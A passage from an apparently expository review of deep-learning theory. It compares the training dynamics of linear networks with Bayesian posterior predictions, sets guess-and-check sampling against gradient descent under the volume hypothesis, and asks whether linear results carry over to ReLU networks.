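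The test error then has three parts. One is the error that would remain after averaging the predictions of many networks, each with its own initial weights and training set. The other two are variances, one due to limited width and one due to limited data. When training reuses the same examples for long enough, the theory reproduces the familiar peak in test error as the amount of data increases. When every step uses fresh examples, small batches slow learning but leave no permanent error, as long as training is stable.

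Whether wider networks train faster or slower depends on how the output and the learning rate scale with the width N. In the scaling that Jacot and colleagues used, wider networks can train more slowly, and the best learning rate changes with N. If the scaling instead keeps the strength of feature learning fixed, wider networks learn faster and the best learning rate hardly changes.

The memory is computationally demanding because the computer has to track every pair of training steps. For linear networks with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, Bordelon and Pehlevan estimate that solving the theory takes less computation than training the network only if L times the square of the number of steps is much smaller than N²P. With ten layers (L), 10,000 steps, 1,000 units per layer (N) and 1,000 examples (P), the two quantities are equal. The theory is therefore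 least practical for very long training, which is the regime closest to the posterior.

Inputs with unequal variances need an approximate version of the theory. In simulations where the variances fell off as a power law, this approximation became accurate at widths and batch sizes of only about 16. For very wide networks under lazy training, the approximation predicts that test error falls with time as t^(−p), where harder tasks have smaller p. With feature learning, the exponent for tasks with p below 1 rises to 2p/(1 + p), at every depth. For p = 0.5, reducing the error tenfold takes 100 times as long under lazy training but about 32 times as long with feature learning.

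### Correlated inputs

Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae returned to closed equations for correlated inputs in *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (January 2026). They studied networks with one hidden layer and one output, trained from very small weights. Their inputs have the same variance in every direction except one, the spike, where the variance is 1 + γ times as large. Earlier work on such inputs had either linearised the early phase of training or, like Advani and Saxe, given reduced equations without explicit solutions.

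The correlated inputs in the two-mode example have this form, with γ = 2. If the network has only output 1, its training reduces to two variables:

dw₁/dt = 2q − q²(w₁ − w₂/2), dw₂/dt = q²(w₁/2 − w₂).

Here q is the length of the output weights, the balance condition gives q² = w₁² + w₂², and the end-to-end map is θ = (qw₁, −qw₂). Only the equation for w₁ has a term linear in the weights. The coupling that drives w₂ is a product of three weights, so at w₁ = 0.01 it is about 40,000 times smaller than the term that drives w₁. The map therefore grows first along (1, 0), the direction of the input-output correlation, and then turns towards its final value of (2.67, −1.33).

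Watanabe and colleagues proved that the full network stays close to this two-variable path throughout training, with an error proportional to the size of the initial weights. In a simulation with 30 inputs, 50 hidden units and γ = 20, the loss dropped sharply as w₁ grew, then fell gradually as w₂ grew. The coupling vanishes and the usual single sigmoid returns if the inputs have no spike, or if the true map is parallel or perpendicular to the spike.

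They also calculated the final test error for noiseless labels and fewer examples than dimensions. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the true map and the spike. Divided by the variance of the labels, the error is

(1 − α0) × [1 − ρ² + ρ²(1 + γ)/(1 + γα0)²] / (1 + γρ²).

With γ = 20 and one third as many examples as dimensions, the formula gives 0.67 if the true map is perpendicular to the spike, 0.09 if the angle between them is 60 degrees, and 0.01 if they coincide. Simulations with 3,000 inputs and 3,000 hidden units agreed with the formula.

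The solution for the training path assumes unlimited examples, so the network cannot overfit. The test-error formula allows for scarce examples, but it describes only the minimum-norm interpolant reached at the end of training. Neither result gives the test error during training on a small, correlated dataset. Advani and Saxe's reduced equations do, but only numerically.

### What the posterior needs

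Correlated inputs do not cause these difficulties for the posterior. For example, the training inputs (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) overlap strongly. If both labels are 1, the minimum-norm interpolant is (1, 0, 0), with squared length 1. If the labels are 1 and −1, it is (1, −2, 0), with squared length 5. With σ² = 1, the number r in Li and Sompolinsky's equation is 1.5 for the first pair of labels and 7.5 for the second, and the rest of the calculation is the same. The inputs must be linearly independent, but they need no particular distribution or relation to the labels. Without linear independence, an exact fit can be impossible, as when two identical inputs have different labels.

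In the Bayesian treatment, the prior contains the assumptions about weights. A Gaussian prior treats all input directions alike, so the posterior mean has no component along unseen directions. A prior with density proportional to exp(−4|θ₁| − 4|θ₂|) instead favours vectors with an entry near zero. In the earlier example with training input (1, 2), label 5 and no hidden layer, replacing the Gaussian prior with this one moves the posterior mean from (1, 2) to about (0.33, 2.33) and changes the prediction for the input (2, −1) from 0 to −1.67. The minimum-norm result therefore depends on the prior as well as the data.

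The choice of squared loss matters less at zero temperature than above it, because any loss with the same smooth, quadratic minimum at the correct label gives the same distribution over exact fits. The formulas do not cover classification losses that keep falling as the outputs grow, since these have no such minimum. Li and Sompolinsky list other losses and other penalties on the weights as open extensions.

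Equilibrium is the most demanding assumption. A network can reach the posterior through Langevin dynamics, but this relies on random noise and a weak pull towards zero, which both vanish as the temperature T goes to zero. Without hidden layers, a weight along a seen direction of variance 1 settles after about one unit of time. Along an unseen direction, only the noise and the weak pull act, so a weight with prior variance 1 takes about 1/T units to lose its dependence on its initial value, or about 1,000 units at T = 0.001. The zero-temperature posterior is the result of letting training time go to infinity at a positive temperature and then letting the temperature go to zero. Ordinary gradient flow has zero temperature from the start, so weights along unseen directions never lose their dependence on their initial values.

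The simplest formulas have further conditions. Li and Sompolinsky's equation with a single r requires an exact fit, one output, P below N0 and large networks. *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* does not require large networks but still assumes an exact fit and one output. With several outputs, a matrix replaces the number u, as shown earlier.

At a positive temperature, r no longer summarises the labels. Let κᵢ be the eigenvalues of the input kernel K0 and yᵢ the components of the labels along its eigenvectors. The equation for u becomes

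1 − u/σ² = (1/N) Σ gᵢ(1 − yᵢ²/(u^L κᵢ + T)), where gᵢ = u^L κᵢ/(u^L κᵢ + T).

Each gᵢ is the factor by which the ridge prediction described earlier shrinks one component of the training labels. Suppose a network has one hidden layer, with σ² = 1, α = 0.5, r = 4 and every κᵢ equal to 1. At T = 1, u is about 1.22, and the mean prediction on a training input is 55 per cent of its label, compared with 50 per cent in an infinitely wide network.

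Calculating an average test error does require assumptions about the data. For a given new input, the posterior gives the mean and variance of the prediction, but the error also depends on the correct label, and the average depends on which inputs are likely. In Li and Sompolinsky's clustered simulations, fresh random test inputs would have made the variance about twenty times as large for the same training set and posterior. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues obtained explicit error curves only by assuming Gaussian inputs and a linear rule for the labels. Lampinen and Ganguli made similar assumptions in their analysis of training dynamics, so the posterior has no advantage over that analysis here.

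### What equilibrium leaves out

The posterior does not depend on training time, so it has no plateau or order of learning. Early stopping has no direct counterpart either, though Li and Sompolinsky compare it to a positive temperature because both stop the network from fitting the labels completely.

The comparison between early stopping and raising the temperature only partly holds once there is a hidden layer. Suppose the inputs are whitened and two modes have strengths 4 and 1. Starting from u0 = 0.001, gradient flow with one hidden layer has learned the strong mode almost completely at t = 2, but the weak mode has reached only 0.05. In an infinitely wide Bayesian network, raising the temperature shrinks both modes by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 4. At finite width the factors differ, but the posterior still has no stopping time.

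The posterior also doesn't depend on what the network learned before. For the target −1, the zero-temperature posterior of the one-unit network covers both branches of the curve ab = −1. Gradient flow from (1.1, 0.9) ends at about (1.10, −0.91), while from (1, 1) it never reaches the curve. Studying pretraining, or how a network forgets an old task while learning a new one, therefore requires a training path, or at least a prior that encodes the earlier task.

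Every row of the table below assumes a linear network and a squared loss.

| Treatment | Further assumptions | What it answers | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned start (2013) | Whitened inputs, aligned weights of equal size, tiny steps | Strength of each mode over time, at any depth | Correlated inputs, competition between modes |
| Pre-existing weights (2022) | Whitened inputs, balanced weights, full rank, one hidden layer, tiny steps | Map and hidden similarities over time | Correlated inputs, deeper networks |
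| Lazy to rich (2025) | Whitened inputs, uniform imbalance, restricted width, one hidden layer, tiny steps | Effect of the layers' relative size on training | Wide networks with one output |
| Random start (2025) | Random inputs, linear target, large sizes, fixed number of steps | Training and test error over time, at any depth | Closed formulas, very long training |
| Spiked inputs (2026) | Tiny initial weights, one hidden layer, one output, tiny steps | Path with unlimited data, final test error with scarce data | Test error during training |
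| Posterior, large networks | Gaussian prior, equilibrium, large sizes | Mean and variance of predictions for given data | Training time, order of learning, initial weights |
| Posterior, any size | Gaussian prior, equilibrium, exact fit, one output, P at most N0 | Exact predictions and model evidence for given data | The same, and fits that tolerate noise |

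## Whether gradient descent generalises like a random posterior sample

The most direct way to test whether gradient descent predicts like a posterior sample is to compare the weights it finds with weights found by guess and check on the same data. Guess and check draws all the weights from the prior, keeps them if the training error is below a threshold, and otherwise draws again. The accepted weights are one posterior sample.

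### The volume hypothesis

In 2022, Chiang and colleagues suggested that gradient descent might contribute little to generalisation. Under their volume hypothesis, among weights that fit the data, those that generalise well take up far more of the prior's volume than those that generalise badly, so almost any method that fits the data would find weights that generalise well. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, add that each minimum that generalises well can have a small volume as long as there are many of them. They grant that gradient descent has further biases that favour generalisation, but read earlier experiments as evidence that volume explains much of why networks generalise.

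The hypothesis is about a single posterior sample, which has more random error in the unseen directions than the posterior mean does. So a proof that averaged predictions are good does not show that a single accepted draw is good.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think the strong hypothesis that training samples from the Bayesian posterior is likely false for real networks. They find one weaker version more realistic, in which training picks between separate low-loss regions in proportion to their prior probability but need not sample correctly within a region.

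In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) object to using volume as the basic explanation for generalisation. Whether a fit generalises well depends on the test data, so saying that the fits that generalise well have large volume nearly restates what needs explaining. They would start instead from the prior's preference for simple functions, and treat the large volume of these fits as a consequence of that preference when the target is simple.

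Guess and check is feasible only for tiny problems. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that a random draw would land close to one particular trained language model with 31 million weights about once in 10 to the power of 360 million attempts. Experiments on small problems have given conflicting results. Chiang and colleagues found guess and check about as good as gradient descent, and better in wider networks. Peleg and Hein (2024) attributed this result to details of the initialisation and the loss. In their own experiments, guess and check did worse than gradient descent, most clearly in wide networks.

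### Wide networks

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) avoids these confounders by proving theorems about matrix sensing, where a network must recover a low-rank matrix from n weighted sums of its entries. Because all exact fits agree on the training measurements, the paper defines the test loss as the average squared error on measurements orthogonal to the training measurements.

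In their first theorem, the width N grows while everything else stays fixed. The probability that an accepted draw has a test loss below any chosen level then converges to the same probability for a draw made without using the data. For Gaussian priors, the difference is at most of order 1/√N. The theorem holds for any number of layers, and also for nonlinear networks whose activation function is antisymmetric, such as tanh.

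The proof applies known results on wide random networks to the end-to-end matrix, since each of its columns is the network's output for an input with a single non-zero coordinate. In the limit of infinite width, the entries of the matrix are independent Gaussians with equal variance. Orthogonal measurements of such a matrix are independent, so conditioning on the training measurements does not change the distribution of the test measurements. For Gaussian priors, the proof also bounds how quickly a network of finite width approaches this limit.

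In the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, x), we observe every entry except x, and the prior is scaled so that each entry has variance 1. At infinite width, x keeps its prior mean of 0 and variance of 1 after we observe the other three entries. If the true matrix has rank one, x is 4, so the posterior mean has a squared error of 16 and a posterior sample has an expected squared error of 17. With one hidden layer of N units, the posterior mean of x is about 4/N, or 0.04 when N is 100. Gradient descent from tiny initial weights ends with x near 4.

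For gradient descent, Alexander and colleagues rely on a theorem by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues about linear networks with one hidden layer. When trained from small random weights on suitable measurements, these networks reach a low test loss with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows. Alexander and colleagues believe the two results together give the first proven case in which guess and check is worse than gradient descent.

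The two results assume different weight variances, however. The guarantee for gradient descent requires an initial variance, before the usual division by layer width N, of at most order N^(−27/2), so doubling the width lowers the limit by a factor of about 11,600. The theorem on guess and check keeps this variance fixed as the width grows. A very wide network initialised from that prior would train lazily and leave the missing entry x at its initial value, just as a posterior sample does. The advantage is therefore proven only for gradient descent from very small initial weights.

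### Deep networks

Increasing depth has the opposite effect. The second theorem assumes a linear network and a target matrix of rank one and length 1. The prior is Gaussian, but each draw is rescaled so that the end-to-end matrix also has length 1. The measurements must approximately preserve the length of every matrix of rank at most two (the restricted isometry property). Under these assumptions, an accepted draw has a test loss below a fixed multiple of the training threshold, except with a probability of order 1/d, where d is the number of weight matrices.

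Alexander and colleagues prove this by first considering the product of all the matrices except the first and last. In a long product of random square matrices, the largest singular value outgrows the rest exponentially, so the product is close to a rank-one matrix except with a probability that falls exponentially in d. Including the two outer matrices weakens this to a failure probability of order 1/d. The difference between a nearly rank-one estimate and a rank-one target is close to a matrix of rank at most two, so a large difference would show up in the measurements. Draws that fit the training data but are far from the target are therefore rare. Dividing their probability by the probability of fitting the data gives the theorem.

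In the 2 × 2 example, a rank-one matrix with the known entries 1, 2 and 2 must have x = 4, so if the target has rank one, an accepted draw from a very deep network would be close to it. If the true x were 0, the same draw would be wrong by about 4. Depth helps here because the theorem assumes the kind of target that a deep prior favours. The example only illustrates the mechanism. It violates the restricted isometry property, because a matrix whose only non-zero entry is x has rank one but all its training measurements are zero.

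### The experiments and their limits

Alexander and colleagues tested both effects on 5 × 5 targets of rank one and length 1, with 15 measurements. Such a target has nine free parameters, so 15 measurements are enough in principle to determine it, although they leave ten unseen directions. The results are medians over eight trials.

With one hidden layer, the test loss of guess and check rose with width until it matched that of networks drawn without using the data. Gradient descent from small weights kept a low test loss at every width. In a second experiment, with the width fixed at five and the prior normalised, adding layers brought guess and check closer to gradient descent. The experiment stopped at ten weight matrices because vanishing gradients made gradient descent too slow beyond that. Tanh networks behaved the same way. Leaky ReLU networks, which the theorems do not cover, did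 too, although gradient descent did less well on them.

Much of the test loss in wide networks comes from using a single posterior sample instead of the posterior mean. With σ² = 1 and infinite width, the expected test loss of a posterior sample in this set-up is about 0.24. The posterior mean predicts zero in every unseen direction and has a test loss of about 0.04. Averaging many accepted draws would remove most of the error, but it would not recover the unseen part of the target, which gradient descent does recover.

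Alexander and colleagues list several gaps in their theorems. The bounds contain unspecified constants, so they are informative only for sufficiently wide or deep networks. The two theorems use different priors, since only the one on depth includes the normalisation. The formal guarantee for gradient descent covers only networks with one hidden layer. The theorem on width fixes the training threshold in advance, so guess and check might still generalise well at every width if the threshold were strict enough. The paper rules this out only under stringent extra assumptions.

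### Where the number of examples comes in

Alexander and colleagues conclude that the volume hypothesis fails when width is large compared with depth and holds when depth is large compared with width. Their theorems keep the number of measurements fixed, so this comparison doesn't account for the amount of data. In Hanin and Zlokapa's formulas for one output, the deciding quantity is the effective depth LP/N, which depends on the number of examples P as well as the depth L and width N.

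A small calculation suggests that the examples matter in a similar way for matrix completion. Take an m × m matrix of rank one whose entries are all 1 or −1, and hide one entry. The hidden entry is a corner of (m − 1)² rectangles, and it equals the product of the three known corners in each. With prior entries of variance 1, each rectangle moves the posterior mean towards the correct value by about L/N, as long as the total shift is small. The total shift is about LP/N, because the number of rectangles is close to P for large matrices. For an 11 × 11 matrix, a network with one hidden layer of 10,000 units moves the posterior mean from 0 to about 0.01, and one with ten such layers moves it to about 0.1. More data can therefore offset the effect of greater width, but this is lost when the width goes to infinity at fixed P.

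In a network with one output, effective depth changes only the typical length of the unseen part of θ. With several outputs and incomplete labels, it also moves the posterior mean towards the low-rank completion.

### When almost every fit is correct

Guess and check produces a random interpolator, which is a weight setting drawn at random from all those that fit the training data exactly. If the labels are noiseless and come from a teacher function that the network can represent, a random interpolator must reach zero generalisation error once there is enough training data. Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025) calculated how much is enough in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*.

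They argue by counting dimensions. Each new example typically removes one dimension from the set of weights that fit the examples but compute the wrong function, and leaves the set of weights that compute the teacher's function unchanged. Once the wrong set has the lower dimension, a random draw lands in it with probability zero. For a network with D weights whose correct settings form a set of dimension D*, this happens after at most D − D* + 1 examples.

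For a linear student network that learns from a smaller linear teacher, the bound is one more than the teacher's number of parameters, however large the student is. Yoshida and colleagues tested the bound on linear networks with two, four and six layers. For each training set size, they collected 1,000 accepted draws with a training loss below 0.01, and the test losses agreed with the bound.

This bound is of little use when data are scarce. A teacher with ten inputs, one output, a constant term and no hidden layer has 11 parameters, so the bound is 12 examples. But 11 generic examples already determine a linear map with a constant term, and gradient descent would find the same map. The bound is always higher than the number of examples needed to determine the map, because the teacher's first layer alone has at least as many weights as there are inputs.

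The general theorem is more informative for matrix sensing, where each example supplies a single number. Take a 5 × 5 target of rank one and a network with one hidden layer of five units. The network has 50 weights, and the weight settings that compute the target form a set of dimension 29, so 22 random measurements are enough for almost every exact fit to be correct. Linear algebra alone needs 25. The difference 50 − 29 = 21 is twice the network's learning coefficient. With six hidden units the bound is 24, and with seven or more it no longer improves on linear algebra. Volume alone can therefore let narrow networks benefit from low rank, but the gain is small and, here too, disappears with width.

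### How the gap changes with more data

Pakman and colleagues wanted to know why earlier experiments disagreed. Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training examples. Yang and colleagues (2026) used much larger training sets and found that in many cases the most common fits generalised about as well as highly optimised gradient training, or better. Pakman and colleagues therefore studied 30, 300 and 600 examples, using small nonlinear networks in which every weight is either 1 or −1.

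They used the Wang–Landau algorithm to estimate how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm takes a random walk through the weights and corrects the walk's probabilities so that it becomes less likely to return to a combination the more often it has been there. Once the walk visits all combinations equally often, these corrections give the number of settings in each. The largest runs took more than 600 hours.

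The table gives test accuracies in per cent for their base model on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. "Random fit" is the most common test accuracy among settings that classify every training example correctly.

| Training examples | Random fit, MNIST | Gradient descent, MNIST | Random fit, Fashion-MNIST | Gradient descent, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
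| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

Three architectures, two datasets and two kinds of training (full-batch and stochastic) gave 12 comparisons at each training-set size. Gradient training did better in every comparison. Its lead shrank in all 12 between 30 and 300 examples, but grew in four of them between 300 and 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the lead generally shrinks with more data, which would reconcile the earlier results.

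The trend looks weaker if we compare errors instead of accuracies. On MNIST, the base model's random fit makes about 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples, and about 2.2 times as many with 600. As the number of examples grew, this ratio rose for all three architectures on MNIST but fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. The experiments stop at 600 examples, so it isn't clear that the gap closes. They also test only single fits. A vote among many random fits would be closer to the posterior mean and might do better.

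### When noisy training does sample the posterior

Langevin training adds noise and a weak pull towards zero to gradient flow so that the distribution of the weights converges to the posterior. *Speed Limits for Deep Learning* (2023) focuses on the case where very long training without data gives the same distribution of weights as initialisation, so that this distribution is the prior. With data, a network trained to equilibrium is one sample from the posterior.

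As noted earlier, the seen part of θ settles quickly, while the unseen part drifts slowly under the noise. In the running example with no hidden layer, starting from zero with σ² = 1 and temperature T = 0.001, the variance of the prediction for the unseen input (2, −1) is

2.5 (1 − e^(−4Tt)).

This is 0.10 at t = 10 but 2.45 at t = 1,000, close to the posterior value of 2.5. If the true map is (1, 2), the expected test error of a single network rises throughout this drift, while the training error stays almost constant. The average prediction over many runs remains correct throughout. A network that starts near zero therefore gives predictions close to the posterior mean if training stops before equilibrium, but becomes a posterior sample if training continues to equilibrium.

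Infinitely wide linear networks initialised from the prior are an exception, because their predictions already follow the posterior distribution once they fit the labels. At low temperature, the slow drift then leaves this distribution unchanged, although each network keeps changing.

Scherlis and Belrose accept that Langevin training satisfies the strong volume hypothesis in principle, but only after unrealistically long times. Stochastic gradient descent has the further problem that its noise is stronger in some directions than others. Suppose the loss has curvature 4 along one direction and 1 along another. Equal noise in both directions gives parameter variances in the ratio 1 to 4, as the posterior requires. If the noise variance is instead proportional to the curvature, which is closer to practice, the parameter variances are equal.

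In a linear network, the mismatch is worst in the unseen directions, where stochastic gradients add no noise. Weight decay does not help, since without noise it just shrinks the first layer's response to these directions towards zero. The network then approaches a prediction with no component in the unseen directions, like the posterior mean but unlike a posterior sample.

### Balanced weights and entropy

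The pull towards zero also changes how the layers share a map. In *Regularization Implies Balancedness in the Deep Linear Network*, Lindsey and Menon (2025) proved that, for square matrices of full rank, balanced weights have the smallest total squared length among all weights with the same end-to-end map. In the one-unit network, a² + b² is smallest on the curve ab = 1 when a = b. Gradient flow alone preserves a² − b², but a pull of strength κ makes it decay as e^(−2κt), so it halves about every 350 units of time when κ = 0.001.

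Lindsey and Menon suggest a Bayesian reading of this result. If a Gaussian prior is conditioned on the end-to-end map, the posterior becomes uniform over the balanced weights for that map as the noise goes to zero. Unlike the zero-temperature limit of the earlier sections, this limit also shrinks the prior variance. On the curve ab = 1, a positive a typically lies between 0.95 and 1.05 if the prior variance is 0.01. With a prior variance of 1, the typical range is about 0.65 to 1.54, so a posterior sample is usually far from balanced. Lindsey and Menon condition on the map rather than on training data, so their result does not determine which of several fitting maps is more likely.

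Their minimum principle does help with that question when the prior variance is very small. The posterior then concentrates on the fits with the smallest total squared length. For a map with singular values s₁, s₂, …, the balanced weights have total squared length

(L + 1) Σ sᵢ^(2/(L+1)).

With one hidden layer this is twice the nuclear norm, so in the example with rows (1, 2) and (2, x) the posterior concentrates at x = 1. With two hidden layers, the sum of sᵢ^(2/3) is 3.08 at x = 1 and reaches its minimum, 2.92, at x = 4, the rank-one solution. Guess and check with a tiny prior variance would therefore also favour low rank here, but it would need two hidden layers and an enormous number of guesses, whereas greedy gradient descent finds x = 4 with only one hidden layer.

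Menon and Yu (2025), in *An Entropy Formula for the Deep Linear Network*, measured how many balanced weight settings produce each map. For a 2 × 2 map and two hidden units, these settings differ by a rotation of the hidden layer. Rotating by a small angle moves the weights a distance proportional to √(s₁ + s₂), so the size of the whole set is proportional to the same quantity. The logarithm of this size is the entropy, ½ ln(s₁ + s₂) plus a constant. For larger maps and any depth, the entropy is, again up to a constant,

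½ Σ ln[(sᵢ² − sⱼ²) / (sᵢ^(2/(L+1)) − sⱼ^(2/(L+1)))],

summed over all pairs i < j.

Menon and Yu also consider noise that moves the weights only among balanced settings that give the same map. On average, the map follows the gradient of a free energy, which is the loss minus T times the entropy. They conjecture that, as T goes to zero, the free energy's minimisers become the solutions that gradient descent finds in matrix sensing and completion.

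The 2 × 2 example is a problem for this conjecture. Every value of x fits the known entries, and the entropy grows without limit as x moves away from zero in either direction. The free energy therefore has no minimum at any positive temperature, so the conjecture would need an extra condition, such as a penalty on large weights.

The solved cases do not provide evidence of a bias towards low rank either. In *Entropic Regularization in the Deep Linear Network*, Chen, Kotwal and Menon (2025) minimised the free energy for losses that depend only on the singular values, a class that excludes matrix sensing, and found that all singular values are equal at the minimum. For example, with the loss ½(s₁² + s₂²), one hidden layer and T = 0.01, both singular values are 0.05, whereas gradient flow without noise would shrink both to zero.

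## Whether results for linear networks hold for nonlinear ones

The exact results described so far concern networks that can compute only linear maps. If each of the four inputs (±1, ±1) is labelled with the product of its coordinates, for example, the input-output correlation is zero. The best linear map therefore predicts 0 everywhere, and more depth or training cannot improve on it. Four hidden ReLU units are enough to fit all the labels. (A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.) The network can do this by computing ½(|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|), with two units for each absolute value. Saxe and colleagues accept that linear networks will underfit complex problems for this reason.

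Results about learning could still hold qualitatively for nonlinear networks, which might also show plateaus or a bias towards strong modes even where the linear formulas give the wrong numbers. Predicting the numbers correctly is a much stricter test, and most of the evidence on it comes from work on the Bayesian posterior.

### Learning curves

Saxe and colleagues compared their sigmoid solution with a network that applied tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, in its hidden layer. They used the same 32 perpendicular inputs as in their linear simulations, each standing for an item at the tip of a binary tree. Each item inherited 1,000 features down the tree, and each feature had a 10 per cent chance of flipping at every branch. Items on nearby branches shared most of their features. On average, the mode that separates the two main branches is about three times as strong as the modes that separate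 neighbouring items, so a linear network learns it in about a third of the time.

Saxe and colleagues compared the networks by projecting the tanh network's input-output correlations onto the modes of the training data. The resulting curves rose in the same order as in the linear network and roughly followed the formula, though the researchers warned that this agreement was probably "problem dependent".

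The task was favourable because a linear map can fit any labels on 32 perpendicular inputs in 32 dimensions, so the task didn't require the tanh network's nonlinearity. Tanh is also almost linear near zero (tanh 0.1 is 0.0997), so a network with small initial weights behaves almost linearly at first. The experiment shows that a mild nonlinearity need not disturb linear learning, but it doesn't test what happens when the task requires a nonlinearity.

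Random orthogonal initial weights, which kept training fast in deep linear networks, also preserve gradients in deep tanh networks, but only if the weights are scaled so that their amplification balances the damping caused by tanh.

Simon and colleagues defend solvable models by analogy with physics, where studying the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom gives intuition about much more complicated systems. They point out that deep linear networks share many features with nonlinear ones, including saddles, sudden transitions, oscillations at large step sizes and a strong dependence on the initial weights. Linear networks also learn their modes in an order that resembles the tendency of nonlinear networks to learn simpler functions first. Simon and colleagues add that any complete theory would have to include the solvable cases.

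This is a good reason to use linear networks to find out what to look for in nonlinear ones, but a much weaker reason to trust a linear formula in a nonlinear network. Simon and colleagues say that the nonlinear models solved so far each give only a partial account, and that no unified framework has emerged. Wendin and Altafini, in their survey of gradient flow, also treat whether linear results transfer to nonlinear networks as unresolved.

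### Gated linear networks

A gated deep linear network consists of linear pathways with gates that open or close depending on the input. For any one input the network is linear, but different inputs can use different pathways, so the whole network can compute a nonlinear function. Each pathway learns only from the examples for which its gate is open, and its learning on them follows the equations of an ordinary deep linear network.

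A ReLU network has the same structure, because each hidden unit passes its input on when the input is positive and blocks it otherwise. *Make Haste Slowly* uses this to describe how ReLU networks learn. It looks for a small number of gating patterns that give the same learning curve as the ReLU network, because copying every gate would reproduce the network's behaviour exactly but explain little.

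Its simplest example adds a third coordinate to the four inputs above. This coordinate is Δ for inputs with label 1 and −Δ for inputs with label −1. A linear map can now fit the labels by using only the third coordinate. A ReLU network could learn this solution with two pathways, one for each label, or a nonlinear solution with four pathways, one for each example.

We can work out from the pathway strengths which solution the ReLU network learns faster. A pathway's strength is the length of the average of yx over the four examples, counting an example as zero when the pathway's gate is closed. Each pathway has strength Δ/2 when there are two and √(2 + Δ²)/4 when there are four. These are equal at Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82. The paper's full solution gives the same crossover, and simulated ReLU networks with 128 hidden units followed whichever gated network learned faster. Below the crossover,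 the four-pathway network learns faster, so the ReLU network learns a nonlinear solution even though a linear one exists.

The choice affects predictions on new inputs. At Δ = 1, the two pathways together compute the same linear map that a deep linear network would learn, so the linear theory describes generalisation exactly. At Δ = 0.5, on the other side of the crossover, the linear map predicts 1 for the new input (1, −1, 0.5). If the hidden units point along the four training examples, as the faster solution requires, the network predicts about −0.56, so the linear theory's prediction has the wrong sign.

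*Make Haste Slowly* also studies a task in which the input names an object and one of three contexts. Some of the object's properties hold in every context and others in only one. The ReLU network learned as if it had four linear pathways. Each context-specific pathway was open in two contexts rather than one, and produced errors that other pathways had to cancel. This arrangement reduced the loss fastest. Adding contexts or hidden layers strengthened the network's tendency to share units.

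The approach still needs assumptions like those behind the sigmoid solution. The data passing through different pathways must share their main directions, and the weights must align with them. Someone also has to find the gates. In these two tasks the gates stay the same throughout training, which makes the mathematics much easier.

### The posterior of ReLU networks

An infinitely wide ReLU network is a Gaussian process under the prior, as a linear one is, but its hidden layers change the shape of the kernel. If two inputs are at an angle θ in one layer, the cosine of their angle in the next layer is

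(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π.

In an infinitely wide linear network, the angle stays the same. The following table shows how this affects predictions in the running example, where the training input is (1, 2), the label is 5 and the temperature is zero. A linear network's mean prediction is 0 for (2, −1) and −5 for (−1, −2) at every depth.

| Hidden ReLU layers | Mean prediction for (2, −1) | Mean prediction for (−1, −2) |
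|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.59 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.47 | 1.59 |
| 5 | 3.68 | 3.40 |
| 10 | 4.36 | 4.27 |

The result that depth leaves the posterior mean unchanged is specific to linear networks. In the ReLU network, the representations of all inputs become more similar with each layer, and the predictions move towards the training label.

Li and Sompolinsky extended their theory to ReLU networks of finite width by guessing that the equation for the rescaling factor u still holds when the ReLU kernel replaces the linear one. The guess is plausible because scaling a ReLU's input by a positive number scales its output by the same number, so a change of scale passes through the layers unaltered. Under this guess, width affects the variance of the predictions at zero temperature but not their mean, as in the linear theory.

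The theory worked well for nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. On labels from a noisy linear teacher, with 100 examples in 400 dimensions, it correctly predicted that wider networks would have a lower test error when σ was 1 and a higher one when σ was 2. The predicted errors also matched the measured ones, even when there were about ten times as many examples as hidden units. The theory also worked on images of handwritten zeros and ones, and with 200 examples in 100 dimensions, where a linear network generally can't fit all the training labels exactly.

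The theory failed when the network had barely enough weights to fit the data. With 300 examples and 20 input dimensions, this happens at about 15 hidden units, where the first layer has 300 weights. The simulated test error peaked near this width, but the theory predicted no peak. A linear network's test error has no such peak either, so here the linear theory gets the shape of the error curve wrong as well as its values.

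The predictions also failed for networks with more than five hidden layers, though they were reasonable for one to five. These networks had between one and two times as many hidden units as examples. Li and Sompolinsky had expected the failure, because a very deep ReLU kernel loses information about how the inputs differ. They suspected that, at such depths, finite networks change the shape of the kernel as well as its scale.

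### A Wishart approximation for deeper networks

Baglioni and colleagues gave the guess a firmer basis and tested it much further. In a linear network, given the kernel of one layer, the random kernel of the next follows the Wishart distribution introduced earlier, which describes an average of N products of Gaussian vectors. The activations of a nonlinear network aren't Gaussian, so its kernels don't follow this distribution exactly. Baglioni and colleagues assume that the kernels do follow it, with the correct average, and call this the equivalent Wishart ansatz. If the network has one output, each hidden layer then contributes a single number that multiplies the infinite-width kernel. For ReLU networks, this gives Li and Sompolinsky's formula.

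The Wishart assumption is poor for a single input. In a ReLU layer of N units, the relative variance of the average squared activation is 5/N, while the Wishart distribution gives 2/N. But the posterior depends on combinations of activations over many training examples, and a sum of many weakly dependent terms can be nearly Gaussian even when the individual terms are not.

Baglioni and colleagues sampled the posterior directly and compared its training and test errors with the theory's predictions. The main tests used up to 500 examples and networks with about ten hidden layers of 200 units each. The activation functions were ReLU and erf, which is shaped like tanh. The data were handwritten digits, photographs of cars and planes from CIFAR-10, and random inputs labelled by a linear teacher.

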